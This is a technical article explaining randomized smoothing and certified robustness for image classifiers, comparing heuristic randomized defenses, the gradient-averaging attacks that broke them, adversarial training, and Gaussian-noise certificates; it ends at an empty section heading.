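# Randomized smoothing: defending a classifier by averaging its scores over randomly corrupted inputs

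## What a smoothed classifier is

Randomized smoothing is a machine learning method for building classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same when someone makes a small change to the input. To classify an input, the method makes many randomly corrupted copies of it, for instance by adding random noise to every pixel of a photograph. It then runs an ordinary classifier, usually a neural network, on each copy and returns the class with the highest average score. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method as a provable defense in 2019 under the name PixelDP. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave it its current name and proved the tightest possible guarantee for the most common kind of noise.

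### Classifiers and small changes to their inputs

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. For an image classifier, the input is a list of numbers, with three colour values per pixel, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Most neural networks produce class scores, which are non-negative numbers, one per class, that sum to 1. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The arguments for randomized smoothing hold even if these scores are poor estimates of the probability that each class is correct.

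Networks that classify ordinary photographs well can fail on photographs that an attacker has altered very slightly. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input to change the prediction. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, define an altered input $x'$ as an adversarial example for a model $f$ if it lies within a small distance of the original input $x$ and $f(x') \neq f(x)$. In one of their illustrations, an attacker adds noise too faint to see to a photograph of a panda, and the network classifies it as a gibbon. Another shows a stop sign with stickers on it, which networks can misread even though people still read it easily.

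Whether a change is small depends on how distance is measured, and three measures are common. The L2 distance is the straight-line size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the L0 distance is the number of coordinates that change. The same change can be small by one measure and large by another, so a guarantee always has to specify which distance it uses. Cohen and colleagues note that, for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. These four changes have about the same L2 size, but their L0 sizes range from 1 to 1,000 and their L-infinity sizes from 255 steps down to 8.

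The evidence for a heuristic defense is that the attacks tried so far have failed, but a stronger attack may still succeed. A certificate is a proof that the prediction at $x$ stays the same under every allowed change to $x$, including changes no attacker has thought of.

Certificates for neural networks are hard to obtain. Anderson and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard, so the work can become impractical as the network grows. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that had gone beyond networks of about 100,000 activations (the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output), and the networks used for photographs were far larger. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by certifying a second classifier, built from the network, instead of the network itself, because it is much easier to prove things about the second classifier.

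### The definition

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, set out the definition in an appendix, in a form general enough to cover many kinds of corruption:

$$g(x) = \underset{y \in \{1,\dots,k\}}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\ \mathbb{E}_T\big[f(T(x))\big]_y$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. $T$ is the randomization operation, a rule that turns $x$ into a random corrupted version $T(x)$, so that applying it twice to the same photograph gives two different corrupted photographs. The most common choice is to add Gaussian noise,

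$$T(x) = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

which means that every coordinate gets its own independent random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. This $\sigma$ is the noise level. The user picks it, and in the standard method it is the same for every input. Other choices of $T$ delete parts of the input instead of adding to it, and the definition does not change.

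The base classifier $f$ takes the corrupted input and returns its $k$ class scores. The expected value $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average of these score lists over all the corruptions that $T$ can produce, each weighted by its probability. Each list consists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so the average does too. The subscript $y$ picks out the entry for class $y$, and "arg max" returns the class with the largest entry, which is the smoothed classifier $g$'s prediction. If two classes tie for the largest entry, Cohen and colleagues leave $g$ undefined.

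The base classifier can supply its scores in two ways, which give the average different meanings. In hard smoothing, $f$ votes for one class on each corrupted copy, so its score list has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The average score for class $y$ is then the probability that $f$ picks $y$ on a random corruption of $x$, and $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to pick. Cohen and colleagues define this version. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) states the same rule geometrically for any noise distribution. The base classifier divides the input space into decision regions, one for each class, and $g$ returns the class whose region is most likely to contain the corrupted input.

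In soft smoothing, $g$ averages the full probability vectors that $f$ outputs on the corrupted copies. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives "cat" scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three noisy copies of a photograph. Soft smoothing averages these to 0.6. Hard smoothing counts two votes out of three for "cat", or about 0.67. Both methods return "cat" here, but they can return different classes for the same network and input.

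Although its definition involves chance, $g$ is a fixed function. The expected score of class $y$ at $x$ is a single number that depends only on $f$, $x$ and the distribution of the corruption, just as the expected value of a fair die is 3.5 whatever the next roll shows.

A user can only estimate $g$'s answer because, as Kaur and colleagues point out, nobody can compute exactly the expected output of a neural network over a random input. The user draws corrupted copies of the input, runs $f$ on each, and averages the outputs. Standard statistics then gives upper and lower limits for the true expected score that hold with high probability. The proofs are about $g$, but the user runs an estimate of $g$, with a small chance of error that can be set in advance.

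### A one-dimensional example

An example with a single number as input can be worked out exactly. Let $f$ return B on the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 and A everywhere else, and let $T$ add Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$. At $x = 1$, the base classifier returns B.

For $g$, what counts is how often $1 + \varepsilon$ lands between 0.9 and 1.1. That happens when the noise is between −0.1 and 0.1, which is within 0.2 standard deviations of zero. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below $z$. The expected score of B is then

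$$\Phi(0.2) - \Phi(-0.2) \approx 0.579 - 0.421 \approx 0.16,$$

and the expected score of A is about 0.84. So $g(1)$ is A, although $f(1)$ is B. In fact $g$ answers A at every input. The interval catches the most noise when the noise sits right on top of it, at $x = 1$, and even there it catches only 16 percent.

Suppose that A is the correct answer everywhere, so the interval is an error that an attacker could exploit. An attacker who starts at 0.89, where $f$ is right, can make it wrong by moving the input only 0.02. The same move leaves $g$'s prediction correct. Anderson and colleagues describe the idea as averaging out perturbations that are dangerous but unlikely, and Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that large random changes drown out small adversarial ones. In a photograph of 150,528 numbers, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical L2 size of about 194, while the perturbations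 in the scale given above have size 1.

The arithmetic is exactly the same if B is the correct answer between 0.9 and 1.1. In that case $f$ was right about a thin region and averaging has erased it. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how this happens. For an interval that reaches a distance $R$ to either side of its centre, the expected score at the centre is $\Phi(R/\sigma) - \Phi(-R/\sigma)$. With two classes, the interval vanishes from $g$ once that score drops below one half, which happens at

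$$\sigma > \frac{R}{\Phi^{-1}(0.75)} \approx 1.48\,R,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the function that undoes $\Phi$. The interval in the example has $R = 0.1$, so it survives up to a noise level of about 0.148. Below that level it still gets narrower. At $\sigma = 0.1$, for instance, $g$ answers B only from about 0.907 to 1.093.

Even a region that doesn't look thin can disappear, and the risk grows with the number of dimensions because noise is added to every coordinate, which increases the total amount. An interval with $R = 1$ disappears at a noise level of about 1.48. A ball of radius 1 disappears at 0.65 in three dimensions, by the calculations of Mohapatra and colleagues, and at 0.14 in fifty dimensions.

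It is harder to say how much this matters for real networks. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and measured the accuracy for each class. Without noise, networks that had not been trained on noisy images had accuracies ranging from 78 percent for the worst class to 96 percent for the best. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the best class had 98 percent accuracy and more than three quarters of the classes had zero. Some of that collapse probably has little to do with the shape of decision regions, since a network that was never trained on heavy noise may classify nearly all noisy images the same way. Networks trained on noise are the fairer test, and they show a milder version of the effect. Their accuracy ranged from about 68 percent for the worst class to about 93 percent for the best at $\sigma = 0.12$, and from about 21 to about 73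 percent at $\sigma = 1$.

According to a calculation in the same paper, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the region of a class lies inside the space that the training images span, no input can be certified as that class once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.708. Yet with $\sigma = 1$, Cohen and colleagues certified correct predictions out to an L2 distance of 3 for 12 percent of a sample from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The class regions of trained networks evidently often extend well outside the range of possible images, where only noisy inputs fall.

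### Why the averages move slowly

The example shows that averaging can remove a weak spot. A certificate also needs a limit, valid for any $f$, on how much an attacker can change the averages, because nobody can inspect every region of a large network.

Such a limit exists because $f$ receives only corrupted copies of $x$. An attacker who replaces $x$ with $x'$ changes the distribution of those copies. If the old and new distributions overlap heavily, most of the copies that come from $x'$ could just as well have come from $x$, and $f$ gives the same scores to a copy whichever of the two it came from.

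The total variation distance measures the overlap as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. As *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018) sets out, it lies between 0 and 1 and equals half the area between the two density curves. This is the same as 1 minus the area under both curves at once. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

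The basic bound is this. Let $s$ be any function with values between 0 and 1, such as the score that $f$ gives to one class. Then

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] - \mathbb{E}[s(T(x'))]\,\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}\big(T(x), T(x')\big).$$

For hard smoothing, the proof follows directly from the definition of total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. The expected score of class $y$ is the probability of one such event, that $f$ picks $y$.

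Soft smoothing needs one step more. Pick a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 and consider the event that the score is above $t$. The probability of this event differs between $x$ and $x'$ by at most the total variation distance. Now average the probability of the event over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result is exactly the expected score,

$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \int_0^1 \Pr(s > t)\,dt,$$

and an average of quantities that each differ by at most some amount cannot differ by more than that amount. Neither proof assumes anything about $f$ beyond the range of its scores. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) draws the same conclusion for averaged confidence scores under Gaussian noise: the smoothed score changes slowly regardless of how the base classifier behaves.

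When the input changes from $x$ to $x'$, the winning class's score can fall by at most the total variation distance, and any rival's score can rise by at most the same amount. The prediction therefore stays the same if the winner's lead at $x$ is more than twice that distance. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove this for any noise distribution in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*.

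What remains is to find the distance for the noise one actually uses. For Gaussian noise it has a simple form. Let $d$ now stand for the L2 distance between $x$ and $x'$. The two bell curves have the same shape and differ only in where their centres are, so everything happens along the line from $x$ to $x'$. In all the directions at right angles to that line the two distributions are the same. The densities are equal halfway between the centres, and the event on which the distributions differ most is "the corrupted copy falls on the $x$ side of the halfway point". Noise around $x$ gives this event the probability $\Phi(d/2\sigma)$, and noise around $x'$ gives it $1 - \Phi(d/2\sigma)$. The difference is

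$$\mathrm{TV} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

The distance depends only on the ratio of $d$ to $\sigma$. It is about 0.04 when the change is a tenth of the noise level, 0.38 when the two are equal, and 0.95 when the change is four times the noise level. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) states that Gaussians with unit variance a small distance $\varepsilon$ apart have a total variation distance of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which agrees with the formula for small changes. Kaur and colleagues quote a finer lemma for Gaussian noise, in which the amount a score can change depends on its starting value. The largest rise the lemma allows is from $\Phi(-d/2\sigma)$ to $\Phi(d/2\sigma)$, and the difference between these is again the formula above.

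In the one-dimensional example, A leads B at $x = 1$ by $0.841 - 0.159$, or about 0.683, and half of that is 0.341. With $\sigma = 0.5$ the denominator $2\sigma$ is 1, so the condition is $2\Phi(d) - 1 < 0.341$, which holds for every $d$ up to about 0.44. The prediction A is therefore guaranteed for every input between 0.56 and 1.44. The proof uses only the two average scores of $f$ at $x = 1$.

The radius of 0.44 is very cautious. At $x' = 1.44$ the bound allows the score of A to have fallen almost to one half, but the true score there is about 0.89, and $g$ predicts A everywhere on the line. The radius is cautious because the proof has to cover every base classifier with the same average scores at $x = 1$. For example, a base classifier that predicts A below 1.5 and B above it also gives A an expected score of 0.84 at $x = 1$, and its smoothed version changes its prediction at 1.5. So no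 proof that uses only the two averages can guarantee a radius above 0.50, which is what the tight formula of Cohen and colleagues gives. The total variation bound gives a smaller radius because it allows for the worst possible starting score even when the actual one is known. The loss is larger for confident predictions. Even for a unanimous vote, this bound gives a radius of only about $1.35\,\sigma$, while the tight radius grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity.

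The following table repeats the calculation at $x = 1$ for other noise levels.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Expected score of B | $g(1)$ | Radius from the total variation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | B | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.68 | B | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | A | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.16 | A | 0.44 |
| 1.00 | 0.08 | A | 1.11 |

Going down the table, the radius shrinks as the scores for A and B get closer, then grows once A is ahead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general tradeoff, in which too little noise gives a weak certificate and too much destroys the information that separates the classes. In this example the large radii all belong to A, so they are useful only if A is the correct class.

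All of this rests on overlap, and some kinds of corruption provide none. Take noise that is uniform, so that each coordinate gets a random number that is equally likely to fall anywhere from $-r$ to $r$. Blum and colleagues show that for a change with coordinates $v_1, v_2, \dots$ the total variation distance is

$$1 - \prod_i \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{|v_i|}{2r}\right\}.$$

If any coordinate moves by $2r$ or more, one of the factors is zero and the distance is 1. The bound is then trivial, because two expected scores between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1.

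A random $T$ does not necessarily give nearby inputs overlapping outputs. Suppose that $T$ tosses a coin and adds either 0.1 or −0.1. From $x = 1$ it produces 0.9 or 1.1, and from $x' = 1.05$ it produces 0.95 or 1.15. The two pairs have no value in common, so a base classifier could answer A on the first pair and B on the second. An attacker would then change the vote from unanimous A to unanimous B by moving the input only half the size of the noise. In the extreme case, $T$ leaves every input unchanged. Any change to the input then gives a total variation distance of 1, and $g$ is just the base classifier, with no guarantee.

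Blum and colleagues show that any guarantee meant to hold for every base classifier must rely on overlap between the original and shifted noise. If a shift $v$ moves the noise distribution by more than $\delta$ in total variation, then the probability of some event differs by more than $\delta$ between the original and shifted noise. From this event they construct a randomized two-class base classifier whose smoothed version has a lead of more than $\delta$ at the original input but only a tie at the shifted one, where the tie-breaking rule picks the other class. So a guarantee that any lead above $\delta$ is safe can hold for all $f$ only if the total variation distance is at most $\delta$. The positive result requires a lead of twice the distance, which leaves a factor-of-two gap. A proof that does not need overlap would have to use special knowledge of $f$, which we lack for a large neural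 network.

### A constant prediction and a correct one

A certificate shows that the prediction of $g$ is constant within some distance of $x$. That prediction may still be wrong, because neither the definition of $g$ nor the bounds above use the true class of $x$.

An extreme case is a base classifier that labels every input "cat". Every corrupted copy gets the same label, so the smoothed classifier also predicts "cat" no matter how much the input changes. Its accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes is 10%.

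The one-dimensional example has the same problem in a less obvious form. Suppose B is the correct answer between 0.9 and 1.1, and $\sigma$ is still 0.5. At $x = 1$ the smoothed classifier is wrong, yet it has a valid certificate with a radius of 0.44. At $x = 1.3$, A is correct and $g$ predicts A. The expected score of A there is about 0.87, and the total variation bound gives a radius of about 0.48, which covers everything from 0.82 to 1.78. The certificate for this correct prediction therefore guarantees that $g$ is wrong wherever B is correct. Researchers usually choose distances small enough that the true class of a photograph should not change within them, which would make a constant prediction desirable, but the certificate does not test that assumption.

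For $g$ to be correct, the base classifier has to be right on noisy inputs. Cohen and colleagues show that, under hard smoothing, $g$ is correct at $x$ if the correct class is the one that $f$ is most likely to pick on random corruptions of $x$. Checking this condition requires labelled examples. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) uses the overlap between Gaussians to bound the expected error under attack over the whole distribution from which the examples come. The bound holds with high probability after training on noisy copies of labelled examples. Because it concerns average error, it does not tell a user whether the prediction for one particular photograph is right.

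Researchers usually measure certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a smoothed classifier both gets right and certifies at a given radius. A wrong prediction counts as a failure however large its certificate. This rule matters because more noise can enlarge the certificates of correct predictions while making correct predictions rarer, as Mohapatra and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Among the test images that their smoothed networks classified correctly, the average certified radius rose steadily with the noise level, from 0.34 at $\sigma = 0.12$ to 1.80 at $\sigma = 3$. Over the same range, the accuracy of the best class fell from about 93 percent to 41, and that of the worst class from about 68 percent to 1. When they averaged over all test images and gave every misclassified image a radius of zero, the average radius rose only from 0.28 to 0.51, at $\sigma = 0.5$, and then fell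 to 0.32.

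## Random preprocessing and voting without a guarantee

In 2017 three groups published defenses that add randomness to a classifier. Most versions average or vote over the results. None came with a certificate, so all three defenses were heuristic.

Most attacks on neural networks use gradients. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and computes its gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. A single-step attack moves the image once in the direction that raises the loss, while an iterative attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Random preprocessing hinders these attacks because the attacker computes the gradient for one random draw of the preprocessing and the defender classifies the image with another.

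### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, defended ImageNet classifiers by randomly changing the size and position of each image, which requires no retraining. Their operation $T$ resizes an image of 299 by 299 pixels to a random side length $r$ from 299 to 330, places it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels, and fills the rest with zeros. An image of side $r$ fits into the frame in $(332 - r)^2$ positions, which makes 12,528 patterns over all the sizes.

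In most of their experiments, the network classified a single random copy of each image, so its prediction could change between runs. For a competition at NIPS 2017, they averaged the predictions over 30 patterns and used a base network that others had trained on adversarial examples. That entry scored 0.924 against 156 attacks and took second place, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) also records. The same base network without the randomization scored 0.773 and came 56th out of 107.

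Xie and colleagues ran their own tests on photographs that every network in the study classified correctly. Resizing and padding unaltered images lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3, a standard network, only slightly, from 100 to 97.3 percent. The table shows Inception-v3's accuracy under three attacks. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are iterative methods that look for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

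| Classifier | Network the attacker aimed at | Single-step attack | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | Original network | 33.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Original network | 52.4% | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| Random resizing | Network with one fixed pattern | 51.8% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| Random resizing | Network with 21 fixed patterns | 32.8% | 81.3% | 62.9% |

The bottom row should have been a warning, because accuracy fell under all three attacks when the attacker worked against just 21 of the 12,528 patterns at the same time. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all the patterns but called it "computationally impossible" because it would take extremely long and might not converge.

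### Voting over a box of nearby points

*Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) starts from an experiment on an image of a handwritten 0 from MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Cao and Gong used Carlini-Wagner attacks to make versions of the image that a network classified as each of the other nine digits. They then sampled 10,000 random points from a small box around each altered image. For most of the altered images, the network classified the majority of these points as 0, so the attacks had moved those images only just across the border of the correct region.

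Their defense turns this into a classification rule. $T$ picks a point uniformly at random from the box in which each coordinate differs from the input by at most $r$ and stays between 0 and 1. The network classifies 1,000 such points and the defense returns the most common class, so this is hard smoothing with uniform noise. They set $r$ to the largest value that did not lower accuracy on a held-out set of clean images, which was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean test images was 99.4 percent for MNIST and 90.1 percent for CIFAR-10, the same as for the base networks.

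The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, aimed at a particular wrong class, succeeded every time against the base networks. It succeeded against the vote 0.2 percent of the time on MNIST and 2.6 percent on CIFAR-10. But Cao and Gong generated these adversarial examples against the base network and then tested them on the vote. A vote count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow.

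The defense helped less in Cao and Gong's stronger tests. One variant of the attack keeps changing the image until the base network is confidently wrong, which carries the image further past the border. When the attacker could use this variant and accept any wrong class, the attack succeeded on all the test images, though the average L2 size of the required change rose from 0.11 to 0.19 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.35 to 1.58 on MNIST. This fits Cao and Gong's stated aim of making attacks harder without losing accuracy on clean images, and they did not claim to eliminate adversarial examples.

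### Noise inside the network

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) added noise to the network's intermediate results as well as to the image. Image classifiers usually pass their input through a series of convolution layers, each of which computes a new array of numbers from the previous one. Random self-ensemble adds fresh Gaussian noise before every convolution layer. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the image and 0.1 on the later arrays. The method ran the network 50 times on each image and averaged the probabilities, which is soft smoothing.

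The noise has to be added during training too. When Liu and colleagues added it only at test time, accuracy dropped to about 20 percent even without an attack.

Random self-ensemble was tested against a Carlini-Wagner attack adjusted to account for the defense's randomness, which was a harder test than an attack aimed at a network without the noise. At one moderate attack setting, it kept 86.06 percent accuracy, compared with 8.93 percent for the undefended network and 47.93 percent for the best of the earlier defenses in the comparison. At the strongest setting compared, it kept 34.75 percent.

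Liu and colleagues gave two reasons why the defense should work. One was that noise disturbs the gradient and so misleads attacks that depend on it. The other was an approximation for training with a small amount of noise,

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[\text{loss with noise}] \approx \text{loss without noise} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noise and $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of its diagonal entries. From this they argued that training with noise limits the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the fastest rate at which the loss can change. The argument is suggestive but falls well short of a certificate. It drops the higher-order terms and assumes that the loss is convex, which is not generally true of neural networks. It also uses curvature as a stand-in for steepness, although a straight slope has no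 curvature however steep it is.

### Attacking the average

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses without certificates, including random resizing, from papers accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference. The papers claimed that all nine defenses hold against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier except the outcome of its random draws.

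The gradient for a single draw combines changes that would hurt the classifier under most draws with changes that hurt it only under this one. An attacker who follows one draw, or a fixed set of 21, ends up with an image that fools the classifier under those particular patterns. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the attack on 21 patterns had overfitted in this way. The attacker needs an image that the classifier gets wrong under nearly every draw. Whether an image does this depends on the expected score $\mathbb{E}_T[f(T(x))]$, which is a fixed function of $x$.

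This function has a gradient too, and it equals the average of the gradients for the individual draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_T\big[f(T(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_T\big[\nabla_x f(T(x))\big].$$

The attacker therefore draws a few random patterns, averages their gradients and takes a step, then repeats this with fresh patterns. Averaging mostly cancels the parts of the gradient that are specific to individual draws. With $k$ independent draws, the typical size of these parts falls by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so ten draws reduce it to about a third, and later steps with new draws reduce it further. The attacker therefore doesn't need to go through all 12,528 patterns. Athalye had introduced this technique, called Expectation over Transformation, with other co-authors in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make images that stay adversarial when the angle or viewpoint changes.

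The attack by Athalye and colleagues lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3 with random resizing to 0.0 percent. It changed no pixel value by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest accuracy Xie and colleagues had reported for the same network was 32.8 percent, under a single-step attack that could change each pixel by slightly more. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws, so a majority vote over those draws would also have failed. However, they attacked an ordinary network, not one trained on adversarial examples like the network in the competition entry.

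Seven of the nine defenses relied on obscured gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. One of the six, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off parts of the network. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks that used one draw. Its accuracy fell to zero when the attack averaged gradients over ten draws per step.

Randomness of this kind fails because it makes nearby errors harder to find without removing them. If some $x'$ close to $x$ has a high expected score for the wrong class, an attacker can usually find it by sampling, which only takes more computation. To protect the classifier, the randomness has to change the average scores so that no such $x'$ exists.

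Region voting is vulnerable to a similar attack. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) introduced OptMargin, which searches for adversarial examples that stay adversarial under small perturbations. Most of the points in a box around such an example get the wrong label, so the vote is wrong too. The paper also reports that the distances from these examples to neighbouring classes differ from those around ordinary images, so a separate detector might still identify them.

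A defense that survives an attack on its averaged scores still has no certificate. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses in 2020, even though most of the designers had tried attacks tailored to their own method. The same paper examines randomized ensembles, which classify each input with a network picked at random from a small set. These had done well against the usual iterative attacks, but an attack better suited to them removed the apparent gain.

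### Applying the overlap bound

The three defenses fare very differently under the total variation bound, which needs the corrupted copies of $x$ and $x'$ to overlap.

Random resizing turns each of $x$ and $x'$ into one of at most 12,528 images. The two sets of possible images have none in common, even if $x'$ differs from $x$ by one step in one pixel, except in coincidental cases such as when $x'$ is a shifted copy of $x$ with a black border. Without overlap, the total variation distance is 1, as it was for the coin toss that added 0.1 or −0.1, so nothing can be proven for an arbitrary base classifier, whether its scores are averaged over 30 patterns or all of them.

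The box used by Cao and Gong does overlap with its shifted copy. If we ignore the cut-off at 0 and 1 for the moment, the formula of Blum and colleagues for uniform noise applies. Let the change have coordinates $v_1, v_2, \dots$. Because a product of factors $1 - a_i$, with each $a_i$ between 0 and 1, is never smaller than $1 - \sum a_i$,

$$\mathrm{TV} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2r}\sum_i |v_i|.$$

The lead has to exceed twice this distance. A unanimous vote has a lead of 1, so it is safe as long as the absolute changes to all the coordinates add up to less than $r$. Cutting the box off at 0 and 1 makes it smaller for pixels close to black or white, which at worst halves this limit.

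Cao and Gong could therefore have derived a guarantee, but it would have been small. On CIFAR-10, where $r = 0.02$, it would have covered changes that add up to about 5 steps, on the usual scale of 255, over the whole image. The bound is not useful against an attacker who changes every pixel value by a single step, because the overlap between the two boxes is then a product of 3,072 factors of about 0.90, which is almost zero.

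Random self-ensemble was closer to a useful certificate. The noise inside the network makes the base classifier random, but averaging over that noise first gives a deterministic base classifier that takes the noisy image. The bound then applies to the noise on the image alone. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the radius for a unanimous prediction is about $1.35 \times 0.2 = 0.27$ in L2 distance.

Liu and colleagues ran their attacks on that scale. At an average L2 change of 0.21, the attack succeeded more than 99 percent of the time against the undefended network and about 20 percent against theirs. To certify a radius of 0.21 with this bound, the winning class would need a lead of about 0.80, for example an expected score of 0.9 against 0.1. Some of their images may well have met that condition. Unlike their defense, the closely related PixelDP came with a proof.

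### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly, and it needs no randomness when it makes a prediction. In the version that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, training looks for network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \ell(x + \delta;\, y;\, F_\theta)\Big].$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the network, $\ell$ is its loss on the altered image when the correct class is $y$, and the maximum is taken over every change $\delta$ that moves no coordinate by more than a set amount. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. Madry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, an iterative attack that brings the image back within the permitted range after each step.

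Adversarial training passed the tests that random resizing failed. Athalye and colleagues measured an accuracy of 47 percent on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, and they could not invalidate the original claims. They saw no sign that the method obscures gradients. It does lower accuracy on clean images, from 95.2 percent to 87.3 percent according to Cao and Gong, who cite Madry and colleagues.

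Adversarial training only approximates the maximum loss, so a low loss on the changes that the training attack found does not rule out a high loss on one it missed. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones, was reported to reach 80 percent accuracy under attack when combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack used in training was weak and that a stronger one reduced accuracy to 30 percent, below that of adversarial training alone. They also noted that training against L-infinity changes gives only limited protection against other kinds of changes. Adversarial training is thus a heuristic defense with a good record, but for networks of the size used on photographs, it does not establish whether any particular prediction is safe.

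### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

A classifier's true robust accuracy, for a given test set and set of allowed changes, is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on this share, because an attack can fail even when some allowed change would cause an error. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because a certificate proves that the classifier is right under every allowed change, but the proof may be too cautious to certify every input for which this is true. The fall from 32.8 to 0.0 percent for random resizing lowered the upper bound without changing the defense's true robust accuracy.

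Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) evaluated both kinds of robustness in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*. Their defense, HyCAS, combines Gaussian noise on the image with random noise inside the network and layers designed to limit how far a change can spread. They report that HyCAS beat earlier defenses by up to about 7.3 percent in certified accuracy, on chest X-rays, and by up to about 3.1 percent in accuracy under attack, on skin lesion images. The certificates cover L2 changes, while the attacks made L-infinity changes.

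A certified figure is a lower bound only if its proof is correct. Dhar and colleagues prove that one block of their network can at most double the distance between two inputs, and they state the same limit for a network of many blocks. But two blocks that each double a distance can together quadruple it, so their certified figures for HyCAS need a further argument to support the limit for the whole network.

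Their figures for plain Gaussian smoothing on CIFAR-10 do not depend on that step. At a noise level of 0.5, the certified accuracy is 65.2 percent at radius 0, 41.3 percent at 0.5, 23.2 percent at 1.0, 9.34 percent at 1.5 and zero at 2.0. It would be wrong to set the 41.3 percent directly beside the 47 percent for adversarial training, because the allowed changes are different. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a change of 0.031 in each of them has an L2 size of

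$$0.031 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.72.$$

An L2 certificate needs a radius of about 1.72 to cover every perturbation the attacker could make in the test of adversarial training. At that radius, the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy is between 0 and 9.34 percent.

For the same images and the same allowed changes, the adversarially trained network has a true robust accuracy of at most 47 percent, with no proven minimum. The smoothed classifier has a proven minimum below 10 percent, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as its clean accuracy of about 65 percent. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from the two published numbers which classifier is more robust to such changes.

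## Gaussian noise and a proven radius

In 2018 and 2019, three groups proved guarantees for smoothing with Gaussian noise. Each proof certified a larger distance than the last, although the classifier hardly changed. The proofs are easiest to compare for hard smoothing, where $f$ casts one vote on each noisy copy of $x$. Let A be the class with the most votes, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the expected vote shares of A and the runner-up.

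In the one-dimensional example, the base classifier returns B between 0.9 and 1.1 and A everywhere else. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the shares at $x = 1$ are $p_A \approx 0.841$ and $p_B \approx 0.159$, and the total variation bound gives a radius of 0.44.

### Differential privacy and PixelDP

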